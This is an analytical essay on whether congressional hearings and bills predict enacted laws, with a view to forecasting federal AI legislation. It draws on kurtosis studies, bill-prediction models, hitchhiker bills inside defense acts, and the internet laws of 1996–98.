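Because they couldn't measure costs directly, Jones and colleagues looked for the pattern that friction should leave behind. Most yearly changes in policy should be tiny, few should be moderate, and a surprising number should be enormous. Kurtosis is a statistic that measures this shape:

kurtosis = average of (change − mean)⁴ / [average of (change − mean)²]²

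The fourth power gives extreme changes a huge weight. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3, and a higher score means a sharper peak and fatter tails. For example, if a budget stays the same in most years and otherwise jumps by a fixed amount, up as often as down, the kurtosis of its yearly changes is 1 divided by the share of years with a jump. The kurtosis is 10 if the budget jumps one year in ten and 50 if it jumps one year in fifty, whatever the size of the jump.

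Jones and colleagues used the Policy Agendas Project's records from the late 1940s to the 1990s to count the hearings and laws on each of 19 topics in each year. They calculated the percentage change from the year before and pooled the changes for all topics. They did much the same for executive orders, news stories and budgets, and added data on elections and the stock market. Average kurtosis increased in the order that the friction model predicts, from 6.4 for inputs (elections, the stock market and newspaper coverage) to 22.8 for the policy process (hearings, laws, executive orders and specialist coverage of Congress) and 72.4 for budgets.

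Within the policy process, though, hearings had a kurtosis of about 29 and statutes only 23.8. Statutes should have the higher kurtosis, because passing one is much harder than scheduling a hearing.

Jones and colleagues did not rely on these scores alone, because kurtosis is very sensitive to extreme values. They had already removed every change of more than 1,000 percent for that reason, and they also ran another test, which estimated how quickly changes become rarer as they get larger. In this test, a lower slope means that very large changes are relatively more common. The slopes in the table are for increases.

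| | Kurtosis | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| House hearings | 29.3 | 0.575 |
| Senate hearings | 28.4 | 0.647 |
| Statutes | 23.8 | 0.448 |
| *Congressional Quarterly* stories | 23.5 | 0.550 |
| *New York Times* stories | 10.2 | 0.885 |
| Executive orders | 9.8 | 0.507 |

On this test, extreme changes are most common in statutes and least common in newspaper stories, as the model predicts. But Jones and colleagues changed the data as well as the statistic. They calculated kurtosis from changes in each topic's share of the year's total, but the slopes from changes in the raw number, which also rises when Congress does more of everything. They acknowledge that this choice affects the slopes, so it isn't clear how much of the reversal comes from using a better statistic.

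Baumgartner and colleagues' results suggest that the statistic is at most part of the explanation. They went back to shares and used L-kurtosis, a version of kurtosis that is less sensitive to outliers and is about 0.123 for a bell curve. American statutes had an L-kurtosis of 0.25, still below Senate hearings at 0.27 and House hearings at 0.33.

The researchers also studied Denmark and Belgium, where lawmaking should involve less friction because the government normally has a majority in parliament or can assemble one. The results were surprisingly similar. Budgets scored between 0.43 and 0.64 in all three countries, and nearly everything else scored between about 0.2 and 0.35. In Belgium, laws scored 0.29 and bills 0.32, although the data there cover only ten yearly changes. The difference between budgets and everything else looks solid, but the supposed difference between hearings and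 laws is much weaker, at least by this measure.

One possible reason is that hearings really do come in bursts. After a scandal, several committees can hold hearings on the same subject within weeks and then all stop. But many laws are routine renewals of programs that would otherwise expire. If so, the low score for statutes is a problem for forecasters, because bursts of hearings would often end without an unusual change in lawmaking.

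The statute series also counts the Social Security law of 1950 the same as a minor technical correction. Budgets do reflect size, which may partly explain why they look so much more punctuated.

Researchers calculate kurtosis separately for hearings and laws, so both scores would be the same if every burst of laws had come ten years before the hearings on the same subject. The results are good evidence that policy moves in jumps, but they don't show that attention gives warning of the jumps or prove that friction causes them. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that fads and bandwagons, in which politicians copy each other, can produce the same pattern.

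They also found that activity on a topic increased more abruptly than it decreased, which may matter more for a new technology. Governments seem to enter new areas quickly and withdraw from old ones gradually. If AI follows this pattern, the first years of serious federal lawmaking could bring several laws close together after a long period with almost none.

### What polarization changed

As the parties move further apart, agreement becomes harder to reach, so the friction model seems to predict bigger jumps in both budgets and laws. *Measuring the stasis* (2024) tested this with data from 1948 to 2020 and found the predicted increase only in budgets. The kurtosis of budget changes rose over the period, while the kurtosis of changes in the number of laws fell. The paper's explanation is that Congress now tends to pass fewer laws with more at stake in each.

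According to *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* (2013), Congress passed about 750 laws per two-year term in the 1940s and 1950s, but about 450 in the 1990s and 2000s. The current Congress passed only 83 in its first 16 months, a much slower pace. This decline could lower the kurtosis of annual percentage changes in laws simply because small counts make large percentage changes common. If Congress passes two laws on a topic one year and four the next, that is an increase of 100 percent.

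A forecaster who uses data from the whole postwar period will therefore probably overestimate how often attention leads to law. Congress now passes fewer laws, which leaves fewer occasions on which a bill about AI could pass, though it can still act on new subjects because one law can now cover many of them.

### Public priorities

Public concern is one signal Congress might respond to. Jones, Larsen-Price and Wilkerson (2009), in *Representation and American Governing Institutions*, compared the public's priorities with what the federal government worked on. According to Baumgartner and colleagues' summary, the early stages of policymaking reflect those priorities better than the later stages do. This pattern fits the friction model better than the kurtosis scores do, because the link to public priorities weakens as action gets harder.

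The finding is about how responsive the government is to the public, so it isn't evidence on whether hearings predict laws. A correlation is 1 if two things move in perfect step and 0 if they have no linear relationship. If, for one topic, public priorities had a correlation of 0.3 with hearings and 0.1 with laws, the correlation between hearings and laws could be anything from about −0.92 to 0.98. Committees might respond sometimes to the public and sometimes to scandals or lobbying, and any of these could lead to a law.

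### Studies that try to predict laws

A direct test would measure whether earlier attention predicts enacted laws across many subjects. Few such studies exist, and none settles the question.

*Where and How Do Movements Matter?* (Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy, 2006), one of the most closely related studies, examines congressional hearings and environmental laws between 1961 and 1990. It uses Poisson regression, a method for modeling event counts, and includes protest, lobbying, public opinion, the strength of environmental organizations and the political climate as factors. Congress passed more environmental laws when environmental issues were prominent on its agenda.

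They also found that the environmental movement had a direct effect on Congress's agenda, but found no direct effect on the number of laws. The movement seems to have helped pass laws partly by first getting its issues onto Congress's agenda. Companies and advocacy groups now work hard to get hearings on their concerns about AI, and the environmental case suggests that hearings can be a step towards a law even when they result from a campaign.

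The study offers some support for attention as an indicator, but it covers only environmental policy. Congress passed more than thirty major environmental laws in the 1970s, with support from both parties, so the study can't show how often attention to a subject leads to no legislation. And because attention and lawmaking rose together in a single period, it's hard to tell whether attention led to the laws or some other change produced both.

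*Determinants of Science Policy Change and the Need for Reform* (Schneiderman, 2016) is closer to AI in subject. It covers 1,224 laws passed between 1947 and 2010 on science, health, transportation, education, and community development and housing. The outcome was the number of lines about enacted laws on each subject in the *Congressional Quarterly Almanac*, a yearly record of Congress. This usefully gives major laws more weight than minor ones. Committee activity was one of eleven predictors, and Schneiderman treated it as a measure of how much Congress relied on experts.

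Science laws received an average of 1,370 lines, compared with between 2,200 and 3,700 for the other subjects. Schneiderman concluded that Congress relied on experts much more for science than for other subjects, and that this explained why it produced so little science law. If so, a lot of committee work on a technical subject may mean that members are still trying to understand it. But the analysis covers only 31 Congresses, fewer than three for each predictor, so its results could easily be due to chance. Much of science law also consists of funding and programs such as NASA's, which are very different from rules for private companies.

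Ryan found that the best predictor of new legislation on a subject was past legislation on it. This makes sense because programs expire, agencies need new powers, and old laws turn out to have mistakes. To be a useful indicator, attention therefore has to improve on a forecast that Congress will keep legislating where it has before. Past legislation is much less useful for predicting laws on a new technology, since there is little of it. Attention could be most valuable for new technologies, but they also provide the fewest past cases to learn from.

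Other research on lawmaking leaves attention out. In *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*, Howell, Adler and colleagues sorted all 17,663 public laws of that period by importance. They found that Congress passed fewer landmark laws under divided government, when the president's party doesn't control both chambers. Divided government can also increase the number of hearings, because a majority that opposes the president has more reason to investigate the administration. After the November 2026 election, Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027 under a Republican president. The extra AI hearings that Hashim and colleagues expect could therefore coincide with a lower chance of a major law.

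There is more evidence on how attention in one place leads to attention in another. Fagan (2017), in *Marching Orders?*, compared party platforms with what Congress worked on between 1948 and 2014 and found strong evidence that platforms influenced the later agenda. *Time Series Interbranch Dynamics in Agenda-Setting Behavior* argues that the direction of influence between presidents, Congress, the Supreme Court and the media varies by subject. *Policy Attention in State and Nation* found little evidence that changes in what the states work on affect national attention, though federal hearings could prompt state bills. Platforms may therefore give earlier warning of hearings than hearings give of laws. For someone forecasting regulation, starting from platforms only adds another uncertain step before the hearings.

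### Other reasons for attention

In the friction model, hearings and laws both respond to the same signal. But committees also hold hearings for reasons that have little to do with passing a law soon.

One reason committees hold hearings is to learn. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner 2005) argues that the problem for members of Congress is too much information. Agencies, scientists, companies and interest groups send them more than they can read, much of it biased, so they have to choose what to take seriously. A hearing is one way to choose, and it can end with the committee deciding that no law is necessary.

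*Information and Congressional Hearings* (Diermeier and Feddersen, 1998) uses a mathematical model to show how a hearing can inform the rest of the chamber too. Other members may distrust a committee whose views are much more extreme than theirs, but if hearings take time and effort and reveal some real information, even such a committee can persuade them of something. The decision to hold a hearing is itself informative, because a committee wouldn't go to the trouble if it expected the evidence to hurt its case. This is a good argument for giving hearings more weight than bills.

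Witness lists may help distinguish general learning from work on a bill. LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning* covers research on conservation policy that began with the expectation that environmental groups with expertise would testify more often at hearings on a specific bill. Members writing a law need people who can explain what its provisions would do. By the same logic, an AI hearing where several witnesses comment on draft text is probably a better sign of coming legislation than one where famous executives discuss the future.

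Members also use the public record to show voters and interest groups where they stand, which political scientists call position-taking. Jones and Baumgartner open their book with a July 2003 speech in which Senator James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, spent two hours on the Senate floor arguing that catastrophic global warming was a hoax. A count of floor mentions would record the speech as attention to climate change, and by length it would be one of the larger entries of the year. But Inhofe was trying to prevent a law, and he was in a good position to do so because he chaired the Committee on Environment and Public Works.

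Committees also compete for control of new subjects. The rules restrict which committee can work on a bill, but they leave committees much freer to hold nonlegislative hearings. *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* (Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner, 1995) draws on interviews with committee staff and every hearing on drug abuse, nuclear power, pesticides and smoking between 1945 and 1986. It found that ambitious chairs used nonlegislative hearings to redefine issues and take up subjects that other committees controlled. For example, a chair might present pesticides as a public health issue when the agriculture committees had treated them as a farming matter. Holding a few of these hearings gives a committee witnesses, expertise and a better claim to the next bill on the subject.

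AI is well suited to this kind of competition because it touches on commerce, labor, defense, education, privacy and copyright. The political scientist Adam Sheingate has studied committees' attention to biotechnology, which also crosses committee boundaries. If six committees each hold two hearings to establish a claim to AI, the total rises by twelve even if no one has agreed on a bill. The competition could even make a law less likely, since more committees would then expect a say in it. But Talbert and colleagues also describe chairs who used hearings to force a reluctant rival committee to act. Jurisdictional fights therefore make hearings a noisier signal, though still of some use.

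Attention may also follow a cycle of its own. The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that many problems go through five stages of public attention:

1. Experts know about the problem, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event causes alarm, along with confidence that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realize how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay for it.
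4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, or feel threatened by the solution.
5. Another problem takes over, although attention usually stays somewhat higher than before the alarm.

Downs's cycle and the friction model differ on what happens when attention peaks without producing a law. In the friction model with a backlog, pressure keeps building, so the delay should make the eventual law larger. In Downs's cycle, the best opportunity has passed, and the chance of a law falls until a new event renews the alarm. Social Security in the 1940s is a good example of pressure building, but one case can't show which pattern is more common. Social Security also had a large group of people who knew they would benefit and kept asking, which many problems lack.

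Downs did think that a peak in attention could have lasting effects, because agencies and programs created during the alarm often survive it. His cycle suggests a fairly short window for the four tests of a leading indicator, so a forecaster should lower the estimate if no law follows within a few years of the alarm. The friction model suggests waiting longer before doing so. The drop in witnesses at AI hearings between 2023 and 2025 could be the start of the decline Downs described or a pause in a long rise in attention.

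### Fewer hearings on bills

Over several decades, committees have also moved away from hearings on specific bills. Lewallen's *Trends in Legislative Hearings by Policy Area* uses Policy Agendas Project data to track these hearings in House committees by subject. The charts come from the book *Committees and the Decline of Lawmaking in Congress*, which attributes much of the shift to party leaders. As leaders gained more control over which bills reached the floor, committees could be less confident that a bill they worked on would advance, so they spent more of their time on oversight.

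However, MacDonald (2023) closely read one House committee's nonlegislative hearings and found that, since the late 1980s, fewer had been about what agencies were doing and more had been about the policies themselves. This finding is compatible with the broader data if "oversight" there includes every hearing without a bill. Some of the hearings that replaced work on bills may then still be about what the law should be, although other committees may not have changed in the same way.

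A change in the mix of hearings can weaken the link between hearings and laws, even if each type is as predictive of laws as before. Suppose 10 percent of hearings on bills lead to a law, but only 2 percent of other hearings do. If half of 100 hearings are on bills, they lead to 5 + 1 = 6 laws. If only a quarter are, they lead to 2.5 + 1.5 = 4. That is a third fewer laws, so a forecaster who relied on the older ratio would predict too many.

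The decline could also make the remaining hearings on bills more informative. When committee time for them is scarce, a chair has more reason to save it for bills that party leaders might bring to the floor. Forecasters should therefore count hearings on AI bills separately from other AI hearings, which the CoCoHD dataset allows for past years.

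## Which bills become law, and inside which other bills

Counts of hearings and bills measure attention to a whole subject. A forecaster who follows a single bill has firmer numbers, because congressional records show how far each of tens of thousands of past bills got.

### The odds at each stage

Most bills do not move beyond introduction. In the current Congress, 1,825 of the 14,757 measures introduced, or 12.4 percent, had done so, according to Congress.wiki's *Legislation Success Rates*. The House had passed 4.5 percent, the Senate 3.7 percent, and both chambers 0.7 percent. The site gives only 7 laws, which conflicts with the 83 on its list of legislation. The figures for each chamber probably also include resolutions that one chamber can pass alone and that never become law.

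Finished Congresses are better for measuring how much each stage raises a bill's chances. Yano, Smith and Wilkerson (2012), in *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees*, found that 13.2 percent of the 51,762 bills introduced in the House between 1993 and 2011 survived committee. The House passed nearly 90 percent of the bills that committees sent to the floor. Nay (2016), in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, covered 68,863 bills from 2001 to 2015 and found that 4.3 percent of House bills became law. Dividing 4.3 percent by the share of bills that reach a stage gives the chance of enactment from that stage.

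| Stage a House bill has reached | Share of House bills | Chance of becoming law | Increase from this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 100% | 4.3% | |
| Through committee | 13.2% | 33% | 7.6 times |
| Through the House | About 12% | 36% | 1.1 times |
| Law | 4.3% | 100% | 2.8 times |

Getting out of committee is by far the biggest hurdle. The table understates the value of passing the House, because it assumes every bill a committee approves gets a floor vote, but some never do. The two studies also cover different years.

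Laws have since become rarer. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Congress Passing Legislation At Historically Low Clip* reports 274 laws in the Congress of 2023–24, and Rogers (2025), on the bill-tracking site BillTrack50, counts 19,316 measures introduced. About 1.4 percent of measures therefore became law, though the total includes some resolutions. If about 12.4 percent of measures still get past the first stage, the chance of enactment from there is 1.4 / 12.4, or about 11 percent. A forecaster who used the older figure of 33 percent would overestimate that chance about threefold.

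The likelihood ratio has changed much less. Nearly every law gets through committee first, so this calculation assumes that all of them do. In the older data, 13.2 − 4.3 = 8.9 percent of House bills got through committee and still failed. That is 9.3 percent of all failed bills, so the likelihood ratio is 100 / 9.3, or about 11. The same calculation with the newer figures gives about 9. In both periods, clearing committee multiplies a bill's odds of becoming law by roughly ten, and a forecaster can apply that multiplier to whatever base rate fits the case.

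In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) checked the official status of 82,967 federal bills from 2015 on. They found 558 with titles about AI, of which 14, or 2.5 percent, became law. Those are odds of 14 to 544. Clearing committee multiplies the odds by ten, to 140 to 544, which gives an AI bill about a one in five chance of becoming law. At that rate, about two of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee by September 2026 would become law under their own bill numbers.

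### Predicting a single bill

Researchers have built models that try to improve on these averages, but accuracy is a poor way to judge them. A model that predicted failure for every bill in Nay's dataset would be right 96 percent of the time and miss all 2,513 that became law.

Yano and colleagues predicted which House bills would survive committee. They trained a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, on 45,191 bills from 1993 to early 2009. They tested it on the 6,571 bills of the next Congress. Predicting that every bill would die gave an error rate of 12.6 percent. A model that used the sponsor's identity, party, state and committee positions, and when the bill was introduced, had an error rate of 11.8 percent. Adding the text of the bills reduced it to 9.6 percent.

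Adding text made a larger difference for the 828 bills that survived, though the overall improvement looks tiny. The model without text identified 119 of them (14 percent), and the model with text identified 314 (38 percent). When the model with text predicted that a bill would survive, it was right 72 percent of the time.

The model learned from the text largely to recognize minor legislation. Words associated with survival included "designate" and "located", which appear in the titles of bills that name federal buildings, and "interior", which may indicate local land transfers. "Energy" and "security" were associated with failure. Yano and colleagues suggest that many bills containing such words are introduced to take a position, with little expectation that they will pass. Text may therefore improve predictions for AI bills less than these scores suggest, because few AI bills are as uncontroversial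 as those that name federal buildings.

Nay built a model to predict which bills would become law. For each Congress from 2001–02 to 2013–14, he trained it only on earlier Congresses, as a real forecaster would have to. The text part of the model learned the typical language of enacted bills and of failed bills, then scored each sentence of a new bill by which kind it resembled more. The other inputs included the sponsor's party, seniority and role on the committee, the number of cosponsors, and the bill's subject.

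Nay's main measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen law above a randomly chosen failed bill. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With the information available at introduction, the model scored 0.83 without the bill's text, 0.76 with the text alone and 0.85 with both. With the newest version of each bill, the scores rose to 0.87, 0.93 and 0.96 respectively.

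The higher scores are less useful than they look. About 87 percent of bills never get a second version, so a newer text already shows that a bill is moving. For example, Nay's model gave the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, a 23 percent chance at introduction and 60 percent with its newest text. But the first score was for a short bill on housing taxes for members of the armed forces, which Congress later replaced with more than 900 pages on health care.

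Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle (2018), in *How Predictable is Your State?*, used more than a million state bills to predict which would reach the floor. On average, 41 percent did. The researchers built separate models for each chamber, using information about sponsors and committees, including a score for each sponsor's past success. The only bill text the models used was the title and a short description.

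| | What the model predicts | Measure | Simple baseline | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yano and colleagues | Survival in a House committee | Error rate | 12.6% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Nay | Enactment, from introduction | AUC | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Eidelman and colleagues | State floor action, from introduction | Accuracy | 68% | 84.6% | 85.9% |

In two of the three studies, a bill's text adds little predictive information beyond its sponsor, party and committee. Politics matters a great deal even in the first study, where bills from majority party members were two to five times as likely to survive committee. Similarly, Yun and Lee (2025) found in *LegiGPT* that the number and political balance of a bill's sponsors helped explain the outcome of transport bills in South Korea. They used a language model only to identify the transport bills.

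Events after a bill's introduction are more informative. When Eidelman and colleagues added amendments, votes and committee decisions up to floor action, prediction accuracy rose from 85.9 to 94 percent. These events are useful for following a bill from week to week, but some come only shortly before the outcome.

None of these three models includes the number of hearings or bills on the same subject, so they can't show whether a rise in attention to AI improves the chances of any particular AI bill.

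### What language models add

Large language models haven't clearly improved on this. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) gave GPT-4o short descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced between 1973 and 2016 and asked whether each one passed. It was right 91.2 percent of the time for the House and 92.5 percent for the Senate. But only 7.4 percent of the bills passed the House and 6.0 percent the Senate, so answering "no" every time would have been right 92.6 and 94.0 percent of the time.

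GPT-4o's training data probably also included many of the bills. When the researchers gave it the first half of each bill's description, it completed 344 of the descriptions word for word. When they told it to ignore anything after the bill's introduction, it still completed 330. A test on old bills therefore can't show how well a language model would forecast new ones.

Le and colleagues tested language models on 99 AI bills from the US and elsewhere, of which 38 had passed. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that a model gets right. A model that always predicts failure therefore scores only 0.5.

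| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model with the bill's text | 0.80 |
| Simple rule based on whether the bill is a US federal bill | 0.86 |
| Language model with text and earlier events | 0.89 |
| Eight language model agents, then a summary | 0.96 |

The text alone did worse than a rule based only on where the bill came from. Adding the events that led up to each bill helped, and this is the closest any of these studies comes to testing attention. However, an audit of the data found that 229 of those events came from analyses published after the bill's date. Someone writing after a law has passed can choose events with hindsight. The highest score is even less reliable, because the models that produced it finished training after the dates of 64 percent of the bills.

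Even a true score of 0.89 would leave many false alarms. If the model were right about 89 percent of passed bills and 89 percent of failed bills, its likelihood ratio would be 0.89 / 0.11, or about 8. With a base rate of 2.5 percent, only about one in six of its predictions that a federal AI bill would pass would be correct. Knowing that the bill had cleared committee would be at least as informative. The real ratio among federal bills could be much lower, because much of the score comes from telling federal bills from others.

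Aroyehun, Lewandowsky and Garcia (2026), in *Epistemic orientation predicts legislative effectiveness among members of the US Congress*, used three language models and a measure of word similarity to rate how far members' floor speeches relied on evidence rather than intuition. Members who relied more on evidence tended to get more legislation through, but the correlation was only 0.14. This style of speech alone accounts for about 2 percent of the differences between members, so it would help very little in predicting whether a particular bill passes.

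### Bills that pass inside other bills

The federal models count a bill as a failure if it doesn't advance under its own number. This is often a mistake, because a bill's text can become law inside another bill, making it a "hitchhiker" bill. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* describes an early example of how ideas move between bills. In the 1960s, Senator Abraham Ribicoff's car safety bill stalled in the Commerce Committee. The next year the committee's chair, Warren Magnuson, introduced a bill with much of the same language and got it passed into law.

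Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, found such connections with a method similar to plagiarism detection:

1. Split a law into its sections.
2. Split every bill from the same Congress that did not become law into sections too.
3. Compare each section of the law with each section of the bills, and score how much text they share.
4. Treat a high score as evidence that the provision appeared in the earlier bill.

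Text matching can produce false matches from legal boilerplate and miss provisions that have been completely rewritten. It also can't prove who had an idea first. Still, it found hundreds of connections between the Affordable Care Act and other bills. Some of the act's provisions first appeared in Republican bills, even though no Republican voted for the act.

*More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) extended the search to whole bills over two decades. It found that about half of the bills that became law did so as hitchhikers, inside other bills. By LegBranch's round numbers, members introduce 10,000 bills in a typical Congress and about 300 become law on their own. Counting hitchhikers raises the total to about 600 and the success rate from 3 to 6 percent.

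Even that count is too low because the researchers included only complete bills from the same Congress. They left out bills that Congress enacted in part and bills whose text passed a few years later.

More Senate bills become law inside House bills than on their own, partly because the Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House. Sponsors of hitchhikers are more likely to belong to the minority party and less likely to be leaders. Yano et al. and Nay trained their models to treat hitchhikers as failures, so the models probably overestimate how much a minority sponsor hurts a proposal's chances of becoming law. The prediction that a bill won't pass under its own number may still be correct.

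Bills included in a larger package can still be removed before it passes. At the end of 2024, congressional leaders cut down a large must-pass package before passing it. Some of the bills they removed passed anyway and others did not, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024). Axios also notes that the original package would have counted as a single law in the usual statistics, however many bills it contained.

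### How 25 AI laws become 147

This problem is especially serious for AI, because Congress has enacted much of its AI legislation inside defense acts. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, runs AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* analyzes 147 AI-related enactments from January 2020 to March 2025. Most came from the annual defense authorization acts.

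AGORA's total is much higher than Stanford HAI's 25 laws for 2016 to 2025, mainly because AGORA can count one section or title of an act as a separate item. Six of the nine examples ETO quotes are sections of three defense acts, which Stanford HAI would count as three laws at most.

| Source | What adds one to the total | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | An AI-related act, or a part of one | January 2020 to March 2025 | 147 |
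| Stanford HAI | An AI-related law | 2016 to 2025 | 25 |
| Le and colleagues | An enacted bill with a title about AI | 2015 to 2026 | 14 |
| Steptoe | An enacted bill on selected AI topics | Tracker as of August 2026 | 1 |

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act became law as part of a defense bill, so a count of AI bills enacted on their own leaves it out, while a count that includes provisions of larger bills picks it up. Representative Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House science committee, introduced it in March 2020 as H.R. 6216. The bill never got its own floor vote. The House added a version to its defense authorization bill that summer, and negotiators from the two chambers kept a version in the final text as Division E. President Trump vetoed the defense bill in December for reasons unrelated to AI. Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021,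 less than ten months after Johnson introduced H.R. 6216.

A tracker that follows only bill numbers would record H.R. 6216 as dead and miss one of the most important federal AI laws of the period. The act, which became law inside another bill, created a White House office to coordinate AI policy, supported a network of research institutes, and required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

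It was not binding regulation, though, and neither are most of AGORA's 147 enactments. ETO found that they mainly order studies and assessments, fund research and training, or bring agencies and companies together. Very few set performance requirements for AI systems. One of the 147 is a section on grants for teaching high school military cadets, which lists AI as one of thirteen possible subjects.

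The difference between 25 and 147 is therefore mostly federal programs and military policy. Leaving out hitchhikers gives a badly wrong answer about whether Congress will pass *any* AI policy. The error is much smaller for whether Congress will regulate AI companies, but a binding rule could still pass inside a defense act, so a forecaster has to read the provisions to check.

AI provisions passed inside other bills can also make attention look less useful as an indicator than it is. If a peak in AI hearings leads to a binding provision in a defense act, a tracker of standalone bills will record the peak as a false alarm. Attention counts that include only hearings mainly about AI will also omit a hearing on the whole defense bill, so an AI provision can become law with no visible rise in attention before it.

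### The must-pass calendar

A proposal that can pass only as part of a larger bill has to wait for one, so the calendar of must-pass bills helps a forecaster predict when it might become law. Congress takes up defense authorization and government funding every year.

Laws tend to come late in a Congress. The 2023–24 Congress enacted 34 laws in its first year (Howerter 2024, *2023 congressional recap*) and 274 in total, which leaves 240, or almost nine in ten, for the second year. That was an extreme case. In the University of Virginia's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?*, the political scientist Craig Volden partly blames the low number in 2023 on the Republican fight over who would be speaker.

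TribLive reports that members usually introduce more bills early in a Congress and enact more laws late in it. The current Congress will therefore probably finish with more than the roughly 130 laws implied by its pace over the first 14½ months.

The last weeks of a Congress can be very busy. The Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive* counts 148 measures that became law between November 14, 2022, and the start of the next Congress in January, or about 21 a week. The current Congress averaged a little over one a week in its first 16 months.

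A forecaster who spreads the chance of a law evenly over the year will therefore overestimate it for the spring and underestimate it for December. This matters most for questions that cover a short period, because any 24-month window should include two annual defense acts, but a six-month window might include none. Congress's deadlines can also slip. The Washington Examiner expected Congress to push many of its end-of-2024 deadlines into the new year.

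When an AI proposal has no realistic chance of its own floor vote, the text of the next defense bill is often the best evidence of whether the proposal will become law. Committee drafts and floor amendments show months before the final vote whether the proposal has been added to the bill, and the text that negotiators release shows whether it has stayed in.

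## The internet: attention and law since 1995

Between February 1996 and October 1998, Congress passed several of the laws that still govern the internet in the United States. They cover whether websites are liable for what their users post, how copyright holders get copied material taken down, and what data companies may collect from young children. Since then, members have filed well over a hundred bills on data privacy, but Congress hasn't passed a general privacy law.

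### Counting bills on the early internet

The best series for the 1990s is the count of bills in *Net Regulation*, for which Benkler (2000) searched every bill and law in Congress for terms such as "internet", "electronic commerce" and "world wide web". The enacted column includes some resolutions that both chambers adopted.

| Congress | Bills with an internet term | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
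| 1989–90 | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| 1991–92 | 23 | 4 | 17% |
| 1993–94 | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| 1995–96 | 66 | 5 | 8% |
| 1997–98 | 275 | 29 | 11% |
| 1999 only | 348 | 18 | 5% so far |

From 1993–94 to 1997–98, the number of bills rose about eightfold and the number enacted rose nearly tenfold. The two rose closely together, but in the same two-year periods, so the table can't show that the rise in bills came first.

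Most of the 29 measures enacted in 1997–98 weren't regulation. The search gives the Telecommunications Act of 1996 the same weight as a bill requiring boxing associations to publish their rankings online. Some of the growth surely came from drafters telling agencies to post information online. The subject matter also changed. Benkler found that until 1995 the bills were mostly about education, libraries and access to government information. Bills on indecency, gambling, consumer privacy and encryption appeared in 1995–96.

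Hearings would be a better measure, but no one seems to have published a count of hearings about the internet, or of floor mentions. The Policy Agendas Project's *Congressional Hearings* (2025) covers all hearings since 1946, so a researcher could count those about the internet by searching the descriptions. The transcripts in CoCoHD start in 1997, too late to cover the first major internet law.

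### The laws of 1996 and 1998

That law was the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, introduced it in February 1995. *Bills by number*, an archive kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, includes a letter of April 3, 1995, in which the sponsor of a similar House bill asked a subcommittee chair to open hearings. The Senate adopted Exon's proposal in June, by 84 votes to 16, without waiting for hearings. Its Judiciary Committee held a hearing on "cyberporn" in July. When the Supreme Court struck down the act's main provisions in 1997, it noted that Congress had held no hearings on the provisions that became law.

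Two House members, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, had offered an alternative that protected websites from most lawsuits over their users' posts and let them remove offensive material without becoming liable for the rest. Congress put both proposals into the Telecommunications Act. The Cox and Wyden proposal became Section 230, which survived the Court's decision.

The other three laws came within a week of each other in October 1998. The Internet Tax Freedom Act barred new state and local taxes on internet access for three years. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Its second title protects internet service providers from paying damages for their users' infringements (Venable, *Technology-Related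 Legislation of the 105th Congress*, 1998).

| Act | Bill introduced | First hearing | Signed | Bill to law | Passed inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Decency Act | February 1995 | July 1995 | February 1996 | 12 months | Telecommunications Act |
| Internet Tax Freedom Act | March 1997 | May 1997 | October 1998 | 19 months | Year-end spending act |
| DMCA | July 1997 | September 1997 | October 1998 | 15 months | Nothing; its own bill |
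| COPPA | July 1998 | September 1998 | October 1998 | 3 months | Year-end spending act |

These lags depend on which bill is used as the starting point. Congress had considered a digital copyright bill in September 1995, which died the next year. The DMCA took 37 months if counted from that bill. COPPA took 29 months instead of three if counted from a House bill of May 1996 that would have restricted the sale of children's personal information. A count of hearings on the COPPA bill would have been nearly useless as a warning, since the first hearing came four weeks before the President signed it. There was a better warning in June 1998, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report asking Congress for a law on children's data.

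A forecaster also couldn't tell from attention alone which internet subjects would soon get laws. In August 1998, the Congressional Research Service's *Internet* (1998) listed pending bills on privacy, electronic authentication, protecting children, security, intellectual property, junk email and domain names. Laws on protecting children and intellectual property passed two months later, and neither subject appeared in the summary of issues still before Congress in the Service's *Internet* (2001), from January of that year. Privacy, security, junk email and domain names were still on the list, and junk email didn't get a law until December 2003.

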